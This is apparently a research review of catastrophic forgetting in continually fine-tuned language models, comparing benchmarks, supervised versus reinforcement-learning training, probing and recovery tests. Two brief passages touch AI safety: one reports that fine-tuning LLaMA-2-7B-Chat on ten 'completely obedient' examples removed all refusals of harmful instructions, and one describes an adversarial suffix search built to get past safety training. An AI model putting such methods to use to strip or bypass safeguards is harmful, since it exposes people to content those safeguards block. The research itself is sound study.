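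A low baseline also makes every method compared with it look better. SAE-FD's score of 52.7 is 40 points above the SeqLoRA score from Wang and colleagues but only 14.5 above the one from Zhang and colleagues. The second comparison is fairer because Zhang and colleagues ran both methods themselves.

Results for methods that protect against forgetting vary as well. O-LoRA's BWT on TRACE with LLaMA-2-7B is −7.2 in one paper and −11.8 in another, while Tong and colleagues list −4.2 for the main task order and −9.1 for an alternative order of the same eight tasks. O-LoRA's nearly equal scores on the long suite (−7.03) and TRACE (−7.16) could easily be a coincidence of the settings and task order.

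Results for the same method also vary widely between papers on the conventional suites. For SeqLoRA with T5-large on the long suite, Liu and colleagues list an average accuracy of 1.4, Zhou and colleagues report 10.8, and Liang and Li's results average 41.6 over the two task orders they ran. Comparisons in which one team ran everything therefore deserve the most weight, but there are very few of them.

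### Scoring, amount of training and starting scores

Scores on TRACE and conventional suites are not directly comparable, because conventional tasks use only accuracy, while TRACE also gives partial credit on three of its tasks. Partial credit can make a loss look smaller than it would under exact matching, so the mix of measures makes TRACE harder to interpret but does not necessarily exaggerate forgetting.

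Even accuracy is measured in more than one way. For classification tasks, Liu and colleagues score the permitted labels and adjust for the model's general preference for some labels over others. Their method reaches 79.1 on the long suite, compared with 77.5 for a reference that cannot forget because it trains a separate adapter for each task. Some of that advantage may come from the adjustment. Zhou and colleagues give tasks with more test questions more weight in average accuracy, while most of the other papers weight all tasks equally.

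The amount of training differs too. Zhou and colleagues made a single pass through each conventional task. The TRACE schedule that Zhang and colleagues followed has 40 passes in total, 25 of them after the model has finished learning MeetingBank. More passes can greatly increase forgetting, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found with rotated digits. Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers do not always follow this schedule on TRACE. GORP, the strongest of the published methods in their main comparison, made one pass per task and had a BWT of only −0.7. It is unclear how much of this result is due to the method and how much to the lighter training.

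A model's starting score affects how much it can gain from training and then lose. Siddika and colleagues tested the original models on TRACE with worked examples in the prompt, and LLaMA-2-7B averaged 30.3 and Qwen3-4B 46.6. SeqLoRA training raised these averages to about 50.5 and 52.7, before training on later tasks lowered them. Qwen3 had the slightly better BWT, at −8.0 against −9.7 for LLaMA-2, but it finished about 1 point below its starting score, while LLaMA-2 finished well above its own. Zhang and colleagues give no starting scores for their four classification tasks, so readers cannot tell what share of its gains SeqLoRA lost there.

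### An experiment that would isolate difficulty

The existing comparisons change task difficulty, answer variety and the skill being measured all at once. An experiment could separate the three by starting every sequence with the same task and varying only the tasks that follow.

FOMC would be a good first task, since it has short answers and lost a lot in the Vicuna run. The experimenter would train one model on FOMC, make four copies, and train each copy on a different set of seven further tasks:

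| | Every answer is a single letter | Answers take many forms |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | Sorting news stories and film reviews | Writing a headline, extracting a name, translating a short phrase |
| Hard tasks | Classifying legal clauses and medical notes | Summarising meetings, completing code, solving arithmetic problems |

"Easy" and "hard" need measurable definitions. A task could count as easy if training improves the original model's score by less than 5 points, and as hard if training improves it by at least 20. The experimenter would measure this gain separately for each model, because a task that is hard for LLaMA-2 may be easy for Qwen3.

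All four copies would have the same adapter size, learning rate, number of examples and number of weight updates. Input and output lengths should match as closely as the tasks allow, since a long summary gives the model far more tokens to learn from than a single-letter answer. The experiment would also need several task orders and random seeds, because O-LoRA's results changed so much with order alone.

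If difficulty causes forgetting, the FOMC score should fall further after hard tasks than after easy ones, even when every answer is a single letter. If variety causes it, the score should fall further in the right-hand column, even when the tasks are easy. Scoring FOMC both by the model's written answer and by the probabilities it gives to A, B and C would show how much of any fall comes from the form of the answer.

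A second round would instead vary the first tasks and follow them with the same seven. That would test whether models forget hard skills more readily than easy ones, rather than whether training on hard tasks causes more forgetting. The Vicuna results don't support the claim about hard skills, and the results on 15 mixed tasks suggest that variety alone can cause a lot of forgetting. Neither study varied difficulty while keeping the answer format fixed.

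## Does forgetting look milder when the model has already seen the tasks?

How difficult a task is for a model is a separate question from whether the model has seen it before. Solutions to old olympiad problems are all over the internet, but a small model trained on them may still fail to solve the problems. Sorting this morning's news by topic is easy, even though the stories are too new to be in any model's training data. Critics of conventional benchmark suites usually don't separate difficulty from prior exposure, because the tasks in these suites are simple and many are also in the Flan collection.

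The right benchmark design depends on whether prior exposure or easy tasks hide forgetting. If prior exposure hides it, a benchmark needs new data and will go out of date as developers collect that data for training. If the problem is that the tasks are too easy, researchers can use an old data set that is hard enough.

### How familiarity could protect a score

A model may improve little when trained on a familiar task, as with an easy one, so there may be little improvement to lose later. Familiarity might also make an ability harder to forget, because a model can encounter a skill thousands of times in different contexts during pretraining, and a short round of later training may not overwrite everything it learned.

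*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments that support this second idea. Some models were pretrained with varying amounts of the later fine-tuning data mixed in. Early exposure helped them retain more of what they learned from that data when they were trained further. The paper also examines OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose exposure the researchers could not vary. They trained its instruction-tuned version on chemistry text and measured how much its error rose on 50,000 of the earlier instruction examples. The error rose most on examples the model had predicted poorly before instruction tuning.

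The OLMo result is weaker evidence than the controlled one. Text can be unsurprising because the model has seen it or because it is easy to guess even without having seen it. Instruction tuning had probably also helped most on the surprising examples, so there was more improvement to lose.

The benefit of seeing benchmark data also fades. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) deliberately added benchmark questions to the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but much of that gain disappeared as training continued. The benefit also depends on how often the model sees the data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a smaller OLMo model gained about 1 point from seeing benchmark data 4 times and 19 points from seeing it 144 times. It is therefore hard to tell how much a data set helped a model just from finding it in the training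 corpus.

These results also mean that exposure could make forgetting look worse. If a model has memorised some test answers and later training erases them, its score will fall even if its skill at the task is unchanged.

### Concept-1K: a thousand concepts in ten steps

Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2024) made an early attempt to avoid familiar data in *Concept-1K*. They asked GPT-4 for recently emerged concepts in six fields, such as economics and health, and removed the outdated, vague and imaginary ones by hand, leaving 1,023. GPT-4 then wrote facts about each concept and turned every fact into two differently worded questions with the same short answer, one for training and one for testing. This produced 16,653 pairs. The model learns the concepts in ten steps of just over 100 each.

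Both forgetting measures use the forgetting rate defined earlier, which is the fall from the best earlier score. Memorisation forgetting is measured on the training questions, worded exactly as in training, and generalisation forgetting is measured on the reworded test questions. Memorisation accuracy is the score on the training questions learned so far, averaged over all ten steps.

| Model and training | Memorisation accuracy | Memorisation forgetting | Generalisation forgetting |
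|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, full fine-tuning | 58.3 | 65.2 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-410M, LoRA | 15.7 | 31.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, full fine-tuning | 68.0 | 51.1 | 24.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, LoRA | 36.6 | 83.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA 7B, LoRA | 41.8 | 80.6 | 8.1 |

These losses are very large, and Zheng and colleagues argue that older data sets had created an "illusion" that pretrained language models do not forget catastrophically. LLaMA was fine-tuned with LoRA, and Pythia-2.8B forgot 33 points more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so LLaMA's higher figure does not show that bigger models forget more. Pythia-410M's figure with LoRA is low because the model learned very little.

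The paper does not test the "illusion" claim directly, because it has no matching runs on the older data sets. Zheng and colleagues distrust those data sets because of their ease and models' prior exposure to them, the same two reasons given in the TRACE paper. Concept-1K changes both factors at once.

Concept-1K also changes what the model has to learn. A model trained to sort news stories learns a rule that works on stories it has never seen, whereas Concept-1K consists of thousands of separate facts, few of which help with the others. An answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. When Pythia-410M could rehearse all the old data, it averaged 99% on the training questions but only 26% on reworded versions. Most of what it had memorised was tied to a particular wording, so how quickly a model forgets these answers is a poor guide to how quickly it loses a skill.

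It is also unclear whether the concepts were new to the models. The first group includes "cultural competence" and "geopolitical risks", which are not recent. A low starting score doesn't prove that a concept was new. A version of GPT-4 got only about 10% of a sample of the questions right when the prompt contained one unrelated example, even though GPT-4 wrote the facts. Many questions presumably have several reasonable answers, only one of which is marked correct.

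Concept-1K offers at best suggestive evidence that familiarity reduces forgetting. After the whole sequence, Pythia-2.8B remembered broad topics such as cultural competence better than niche ones such as spatial audio. Zheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining covered the broad topics more, but they did not count how often each topic appeared. Pythia-410M's memorisation accuracy did not rise steadily with more pretraining overall. It was 29.6 without any pretraining, 64.3 after 10,000 steps and 58.3 after the full 143,000.

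### MRCL: choosing tasks by date, score and surprise

A more recent benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), consists of existing data sets chosen because a current model is unlikely to know them well. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The table lists its five tasks in training order, with the scores of Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, before it was trained on any of them. The model could reason before answering.

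| Task | What the model does | Released | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBookVQA | Answers questions about medical images | June 2025 | 48.7 |
| Navigation | Finds the shortest route across a grid | October 2025 | 20.8 |
| We-Math2.0 | Solves geometry problems | August 2025 | 39.1 |
| Puzzle | Works out how pieces of an image fit together | October 2025 | 24.8 |
| FinMME | Reads financial charts | May 2025 | 39.0 |

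Luo and colleagues looked for recent release dates, low starting scores and correct answers that the model found surprising. They measured surprise by negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The model receives the question and then the correct answer one token at a time, and the experimenter records the probability it gave to each token before seeing it:

NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The NLL is (0.11 + 0.22) / 2, or about 0.16. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, it would be (0.69 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.50. A higher NLL means the model gave the answer a lower probability per token. NLL was generally higher on MRCL than on an older suite of image tasks.

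A high NLL can mean that a question is unfamiliar or that it is difficult. If a model gives each option in a four-option question a probability of 0.25, the NLL is 1.39, whether the model has seen the question many times or never. A low starting score is ambiguous in the same way. Two of the three criteria therefore select for difficulty at least as much as for novelty.

The release dates are better evidence that the tasks were new to the model, though not proof. All five data sets were public before the Qwen3-VL technical report came out in November 2025. A new data set can also contain old material. The questions in MedBookVQA, for example, come from open-access medical books, which may have been online for years.

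### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Luo and colleagues built MRCL to settle an argument about whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning causes more forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a given answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common version of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's grade with the group average. Two studies in 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

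Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, one at a time, and measured forgetting on six general tests, including MMLU. Their comparison is unusually careful because they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the model improved at its new task, its general scores hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised training.

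Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. Training starts from answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to settle on a correct answer close to the model's original outputs. In a small experiment, a network had to identify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. A network that tends to output "4" can keep doing so for even digits under reinforcement learning, whereas supervised labels might force it to output "8". When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels as close as possible to the network's existing outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

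They measured the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers. KL divergence on the new task alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a sequence of seven older image data sets, including ScienceQA. Forgetting averaged 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 with GRPO. Supervised training also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5 to 30.6, while GRPO left it at 48.3. The pattern held for a text-only model trained on GSM8K and medical exam questions, where forgetting was about 9 to 10 points with supervised training and 1 to 2 with GRPO. These are single runs, but they cover several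 models and task orders.

Lai and colleagues explain the result differently. If all the sampled answers to a question get the same grade, the question gives GRPO no training signal, so questions that are far too hard don't change the model. Supervised training pushes the model towards the correct answer even on those questions. One of their own results fits this explanation poorly. When they removed the questions the model never got right, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although this also left much less training data.

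Luo and colleagues object that these studies used old or narrow tasks. The data sets used by Lai and colleagues came out two to seven years before the model. On MRCL, reinforcement learning did cause forgetting. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, including GSPO, a variant of GRPO that controls updates using the probability of the whole answer instead of that of each token. The last two columns come from the published scores and leave out the final task because the model can't yet have forgotten it.

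| Method | Mean score when learned | Mean score at the end | Points lost per earlier task | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 | 40.30 | 28.1 | 76% |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 13.6 | 45% |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 17.7 | 41% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot much less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, as was the case at 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. MRCL therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but contradicts the claim that it is naturally immune to it. GSPO lost more points than GRPO because it had gained more, but it kept a slightly larger share of that gain.

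The comparison with supervised training isn't quite fair, because the supervised models had to answer at once while the reinforcement-learning models could reason first. That matters on a task like Navigation. However, Lai and colleagues also ran GRPO without reasoning, and it finished with almost the same average accuracy as before, so reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Supervised fine-tuning may also look bad because researchers choose settings only for performance on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that it causes far less forgetting than earlier papers suggest if researchers choose settings that preserve old abilities as well as teach the new task. This objection applies more strongly to the comparisons that used a single setting than to the work of Shenfeld and colleagues, who tried a wide range of settings.

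### One task causes most of the loss on MRCL

Navigation accounts for 57% to 60% of the points lost by each of the three methods. With GSPO, the navigation score fell from 85.9 to 43.2, while the average loss on the other three earlier tasks was 9.3 points, about half the figure in the table.

Part of the reason may be the scoring, which counts a route as correct only if every move is right. If a route has ten moves and the model gets each one right 98.5% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 86% of the routes. If its accuracy per move falls to 92%, it will complete only 43%. A modest loss of skill could therefore produce the whole 43-point fall. The published scores don't include accuracy per move, which would show whether this happened.

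The results on KL divergence are also less clear-cut than Luo and colleagues suggest. They argue that keeping the model's answers stable on the current task does not protect old tasks, because the two may have little in common. What matters is how far the answers drift on the old tasks, and they prove a limit on the damage:

Loss on an old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The limit is very loose for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 2,048 tokens and a D of only 0.001, the limit is 1.01, which is more than the model could lose.

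Penalising drift on the current task sometimes helped. With this penalty, GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model learned almost as much as plain GRPO and finished 3.7 points higher, but on the 2-billion-parameter model it learned 7 points less and finished 2 points lower. Luo and colleagues' own method worked better. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most and limits how much later training changes them. Adding it to GSPO on the 4-billion-parameter model cut the average loss from 17.7 points to 3.0.

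### Is exposure the reason?

The closest thing to a comparison between old and new tasks comes from two groups that both trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO. Lai and colleagues report forgetting of 0.2 points over three older data sets. Luo and colleagues' scores on MRCL work out to an average loss of 11.9 points per earlier task. With supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 25.0 points.

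Prior exposure is only one possible explanation for this large difference. MRCL has five tasks instead of three, its tasks are harder and more varied, and one is scored all-or-nothing. Luo and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high for reinforcement learning.

High starting scores may partly explain why models seem to forget little on older tasks. In the seven-task experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 90.5 on ScienceQA before training. GRPO raised this to 95.6, and it had fallen to 93.0 by the end. The loss was only 2.6 points, but that was about half of the 5.1 points gained. GRPO lost a similar share of its gains on MRCL. However, ScienceQA is only one of the seven tasks, and the gain on it was small.

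Old data can also reveal forgetting under reinforcement learning. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), training with GRPO caused about 20 points of forgetting on ImageNet-R, an image-recognition data set from 2020, split into ten tasks with different classes. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) also reports substantial forgetting with another reinforcement-learning method when successive tasks differed sharply, and attributes the forgetting to those differences.

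Preliminary GRPO runs on legal data in *CapTrack* also reduced general capabilities by about 4% on average, with larger drops in following instructions and keeping to a required format.

So neither Concept-1K nor MRCL isolates the effect of prior exposure. Choosing surprising answers may itself increase forgetting, whether or not the model has seen those answers before. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right that forgetting grows with how much training changes a model's answers, supervised training on answers to which the model assigns low probability should cause more forgetting.

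### Changing exposure without changing the task

A controlled test would give the same task to two models that differ only in whether their earlier training data included it. Open models such as OLMo make this possible because researchers can continue pretraining them on data of their choice.

The experimenter could take two data sets, A and B, and two copies of the same partly trained model. The first copy would train on A's training examples mixed into ordinary text, and the second would train on B's. Each data set would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other. If A were harder than B, the difference would affect both copies and largely cancel out.

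Both copies would next learn A and B, followed by the same series of unrelated tasks. They should reach the same score on each data set before moving on, even if the familiar data set needs less training. Otherwise a difference in forgetting might only reflect how well each copy had learned the task. The experimenter would also have to record the amount of training, because a copy that needs fewer updates has had less chance to lose its other abilities.

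The experimenter should check how much exposure to the tasks is enough to change scores, since four repetitions barely changed them in *Train Once, Answer All*. The test questions themselves should stay out of pretraining. If the model had memorised their answers, a falling score could mean either that the skill had weakened or that the model had forgotten those particular answers.

Testing an easy and a hard pair of data sets would show whether exposure protects both kinds of task. If the model copy that had already seen the tasks retained more on both, a benchmark's age would matter in its own right. If the copies forgot equally, researchers could keep using old data sets that are difficult and varied enough. The work on early exposure has already shown that exposure can be manipulated in this way. Doing so with TRACE and the long suite would directly test the complaint about Flan.

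## Does a falling score mean that the knowledge is gone?

A score can fall even though the model still stores everything it needs for the task. The model may no longer connect the instruction with the right skill, or it may answer in the wrong form. This looked like what happened on TRACE when the FOMC scores collapsed and then recovered. If such cases are common, benchmarks overstate how much models forget.

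Researchers usually test whether the knowledge is gone by giving the model some help and checking whether its old score comes back. But a model that recovers after seeing thousands of examples of the old task may have learned it again rather than remembered it. Recovery is good evidence of memory only if the help did not supply the knowledge being tested.

### Reading an old task from the model's internal states

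Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an internal state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To test an old task, the experimenter freezes the model's weights after the last task in the training sequence, trains a new probe on labelled examples of the old task, and measures the probe's accuracy on test examples. Because the weights are frozen, the probe can use only what the internal states already contain.

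In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) trained BERT in sequence on the five-task version of the standard suite, using four different task orders. They then froze the model and trained a separate one-layer probe for each task. Average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all the tasks together. Earlier researchers had found that BERT could score almost zero on its first task after such a sequence.

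Part of this recovery occurs because the probes had fewer labels to choose from. BERT's original output layer chose among the 33 labels of all five tasks, while each probe chose only among the labels of its own task, so a probe for news topics could not predict a star rating. Tao and colleagues found that the internal states for classes from different tasks came to overlap, while those for classes within a task stayed separate. Probes also did much better than the original output layers on question answering, where the model marks the answer in a passage.

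*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) removed this advantage by making each probe choose among the classes of every task. It also used conventional classification data, including a class-incremental test of intent classification with 15 tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%, but probing accuracy barely changed after the second task. If the tasks are equal in size, a model that gets everything right on the latest task and everything wrong on the others scores 6.7%, so the final 10% is roughly what to expect from a model that nearly always answers with recent labels.

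The researchers traced the fall to the output layer, where the numbers that represent old labels had drifted away from the internal states they used to match. They then froze the model after the first task, along with the parts of the output layer that handle old labels. This simple method matched or beat many specialised ones.

### What a probe cannot show

High probing accuracy does not prove that a model remembers a task. *Learn or Recall?* found that probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal states with labelled examples, could distinguish the classes of all 15 tasks when the model had trained on only the first. The model could not have remembered the other 14, but its internal states were detailed enough for the probes to learn them.

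Even models trained from random weights, without pretraining, had high probing accuracy after the sequence of intent classification tasks. Pretraining made a considerable difference on the harder task of identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. Probing a model on an easy task may therefore be a poor way to find out what knowledge survived.

Tao and colleagues also gave the probes a lot of training data, using each task's full training set of 115,000 examples. They chose one-layer probes because a more complex probe can learn more of the task by itself, though researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. It is more informative to train the same kind of probe before the model learns a task, just after, and at the end of the sequence. Tao and colleagues did this with BERT and found that it kept most of what it had gained, though it lost somewhat more when replay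 was rare or absent.

A probe also cannot show that the model can use the information it holds. The small classifier does the final step, which the model may no longer be able to do itself.

### A recovery test that cannot teach the answers

In *Spurious Forgetting*, Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem of reteaching by using invented facts. They made up 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

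Accuracy on the first set of questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps. To test recovery, the researchers retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. One person's invented birthday cannot be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the other half. Even at the end of training on the new people, retraining returned accuracy to 96%, compared with 11% without it, so about 85 of the 89 lost points were recoverable.

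The researchers call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps mostly undid the weight changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions, and the later steps changed the weights in different directions. The layers closest to the input seemed to matter most, so the researchers tried freezing them. These are the final accuracies:

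| Method | Old people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC (protects important weights) | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Freezing eight layers | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Freezing seven layers, stopping training early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing needs no old data and quadruples the score on the old questions. But the model still gets more than half of those questions wrong, and replay works much better.

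### Freezing layers on TRACE

TRACE was one of four more realistic settings in which Zheng and colleagues tested freezing. The others were Concept-1K, a data set for editing facts, and safety training. On TRACE, they trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with and without its first three layers frozen:

| Task | Just after learning, nothing frozen | At the end, nothing frozen | At the end, three layers frozen |
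|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 56.6 | 45.9 | 51.5 |
| FOMC | 71.3 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| MeetingBank | 74.1 | 70.2 | 67.6 |
| Py150 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| ScienceQA | 59.3 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| NumGLUE-cm | 65.3 | 27.2 | 55.6 |
| NumGLUE-ds | 67.8 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| 20Minuten | 42.0 | 42.0 | 43.4 |
| Average | – | 47.4 | 53.2 |

The average rose by 5.8 points, but about 60% of that gain came from NumGLUE-cm, where the model answered 23 more of the 81 test questions correctly. Freezing layers recovered none of the 35 points lost on ScienceQA. The detailed scores also need some caution because the paper lists identical C-STANCE scores at seven consecutive stages for models with one and two frozen layers, which looks like a copying error.

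Freezing is also weaker evidence than the recovery test. It prevents many weight changes, including any that would have erased knowledge, so an improvement does not show that the knowledge would have survived without freezing. On Concept-1K, where the model must learn many new facts, the best version of freezing raised accuracy on the training questions from 36.0 to 42.2, but freezing six layers lowered it to 30.3.

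In a safety test, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful instruction. After training on ten examples that turned it into a completely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then brought its safety score back to about 99%. The original safety training had probably survived in some form, but refusing is a simple response that a model might also learn afresh from ten examples. Training a model that had no safety training on the same ten refusals would help to show which explanation is right.

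### How an old fact can come back by itself

Sometimes a score recovers without retraining on old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied this with two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. For example, group A's hometowns came from one list of cities and group B's from another. After pretraining a model on both groups, the researchers trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Accuracy on group A collapsed, partly recovered while the model was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined.

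The collapse happens because questions about hometowns all have the same form, so they produce partly similar internal states. At first, every new example raises the scores of B's cities, even for the old people. Suppose an old person's hometown is Boston, and the model gives Boston a score of 8, another city on A's list a 5, and Denver, which is on B's list, a 4. If the new examples add 5 points to every city on B's list, Denver gets the top score, 9. Boston still scores higher than the other city on A's list, so the model retains the fact even though it now answers Denver.

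As the model learns each new person's hometown, the general push stops being useful. The network also has a normalisation step that keeps the overall size of its internal states fixed. A large shared push therefore leaves less room for the details that distinguish one person from another, and further training removes it. Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's scores for each old fact into two parts:

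Change = shift shared by similar old facts + change specific to this fact

Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. That decline comes from changes specific to each fact and is the lasting kind of forgetting.

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pretrained on real text, on real facts it could already recall. Its recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when the new training data paired invented people with random employers, cities and languages. It did not recover when the data paired real products with their manufacturers. The type of product partly predicts the type of manufacturer, so the general push remains useful and training never removes it.

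In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix recovered most of the old facts, though it also lowered accuracy on the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model had mainly lost access to facts it still stored, although the tests covered only one pretrained model and short factual answers.

Evidence that a model can recover knowledge does not show which facts it will recover. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites related work in which internal accessibility predicted recovery across models but did not reliably identify which individual facts each model would recover.

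### Partial explanations and meaningless suffixes

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, tried to restore models' old answers without changing their weights. They used the long suite of 15 conventional tasks, but trained the models to write an explanation with each answer. Adding explanations led to substantial forgetting on this suite. Without replay, the forgetting rate was 17.9 points for Llama-2-7B and 30.2 for Mistral-7B, which is comparable to many results on TRACE.

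First, they gave the models the beginning of a correct explanation and let them continue. To return reliably to their earlier scores on the inference tasks MNLI and RTE, Llama-2-13B needed the first 40% of the explanation, Llama-2-7B 50% and Qwen2-0.5B 80%. But GPT-4o judged that these openings often contained the key information, with the first 40% containing it in about a quarter of cases and the first 50% in nearly half. The larger models recovered part of their performance with only the first 20%, which rarely revealed the answer.

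The second method added a string of meaningless text to the end of the instruction. Without this text, one model answered an inference question with "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a task it had learned later, Yahoo Answers. With the text, it correctly answered "entailment". For each task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before later training but wrongly afterwards. The added text restored about 90% or more of the correct answers, including all of Mistral-7B's on MNLI.

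However, the researchers searched for a different string for each question, using the correct answer or the opening of a suitable explanation as the target. Their method was originally designed to make models produce text that their safety training would normally prevent. On a task with two or three labels, pushing a model away from a wrong answer will often produce the right one.

The recovery rate may therefore partly measure how easily a prompt can steer the model. A useful control would aim the same search at wrong labels, or at questions the model had never answered correctly. If those searches succeeded just as often, the 90% would be weak evidence that the model had retained the knowledge.

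Sun and colleagues found some further evidence for their explanation when they estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. Models relied less on the instruction when they wrote wrong explanations than when they wrote correct ones. The "Health and Wellness" answer fits this finding well, since the model seems to have ignored the task it was given.

### Can a few examples bring a task back?

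In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) propose measuring forgetting after a small, fixed amount of retraining. They tested image classifiers on sequences of up to 20 tasks, made from handwritten digits and small photographs. Before testing a model on a task, they gave it one, two, five or ten examples and made ten small updates to its weights.

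Without this help, models trained with no protection often scored close to chance on old tasks. With five examples, they scored close to models trained with replay throughout. The same help raised scores much more on old tasks than on tasks the models had not yet learned, so the models were probably not relearning the old tasks from scratch. A similar comparison would strengthen the suffix experiments. These results do not show that language models would recover as well on TRACE or a conventional text suite.

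For a language model, the easiest version would be to put the examples in the prompt, which Inamdar and colleagues leave to future work. Results from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, suggest that this can fail. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on TRACE, adding a new LoRA adapter for each task, and tested it on six general tasks. Putting five examples in the prompt raised the original model's average score from 49.9 to 54.4, but lowered the trained model's from 46.2 to 38.1.

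Yet Jiang and colleagues also found signs that the old skills were still there. They averaged the activity that worked examples of a task produced in certain parts of the original model, and called the result a function vector. In one experiment, adding this vector to the internal states of models trained on other instruction tasks raised their scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised a HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The skill seems to have survived, but training badly damaged the model's ability to use it when given examples in a prompt.

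### What about meeting summaries?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from labels, short facts or images. Sun and colleagues say that the link between pseudo forgetting and particular kinds of task, such as summarisation, is unexplored. An ordinary probe cannot test whether a model could still write a summary, because a summary has no fixed list of possible answers. A probe might detect that a meeting was about the budget, but it could not show whether the model could explain what the council decided.

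A change of form could still explain very large losses, such as Vicuna's fall from 62.6 to 16.0 on MeetingBank. Suppose the reference summary has 60 words and the model, which has got used to brief answers, writes only five. Even if all five match the reference in the right order, the score is low:

ROUGE-L = 2 × 5 / (5 + 60) = 0.15

A model could therefore get a score like Vicuna's just by writing short summaries, or by writing long ones about the wrong parts of the meeting. It is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

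Scores on tasks with long outputs don't always fall sharply, either. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-3's MeetingBank score fell by only 4 points over the whole sequence. It was still 70.2 just after training on ScienceQA, when scores collapsed on C-STANCE and FOMC, the two tasks with single-letter answers.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, sequences of generation tasks usually caused more forgetting than sequences of classification tasks. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lost 5.6 points from an average of 25.0 on one generation sequence, and 2.3 points from an average of 86.1 on a classification sequence. These figures don't measure how much of the loss a little retraining would recover.

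For MeetingBank, the experimenter should first check the length of the summaries, then whether they include the main decisions. The next step could be to train both the model and its original version on the same 20 summaries of other meetings. If only the model that had once learned the task reached a high score, it had probably kept much of the skill. If both improved equally, the examples had probably taught them the task.

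### What has the user lost?

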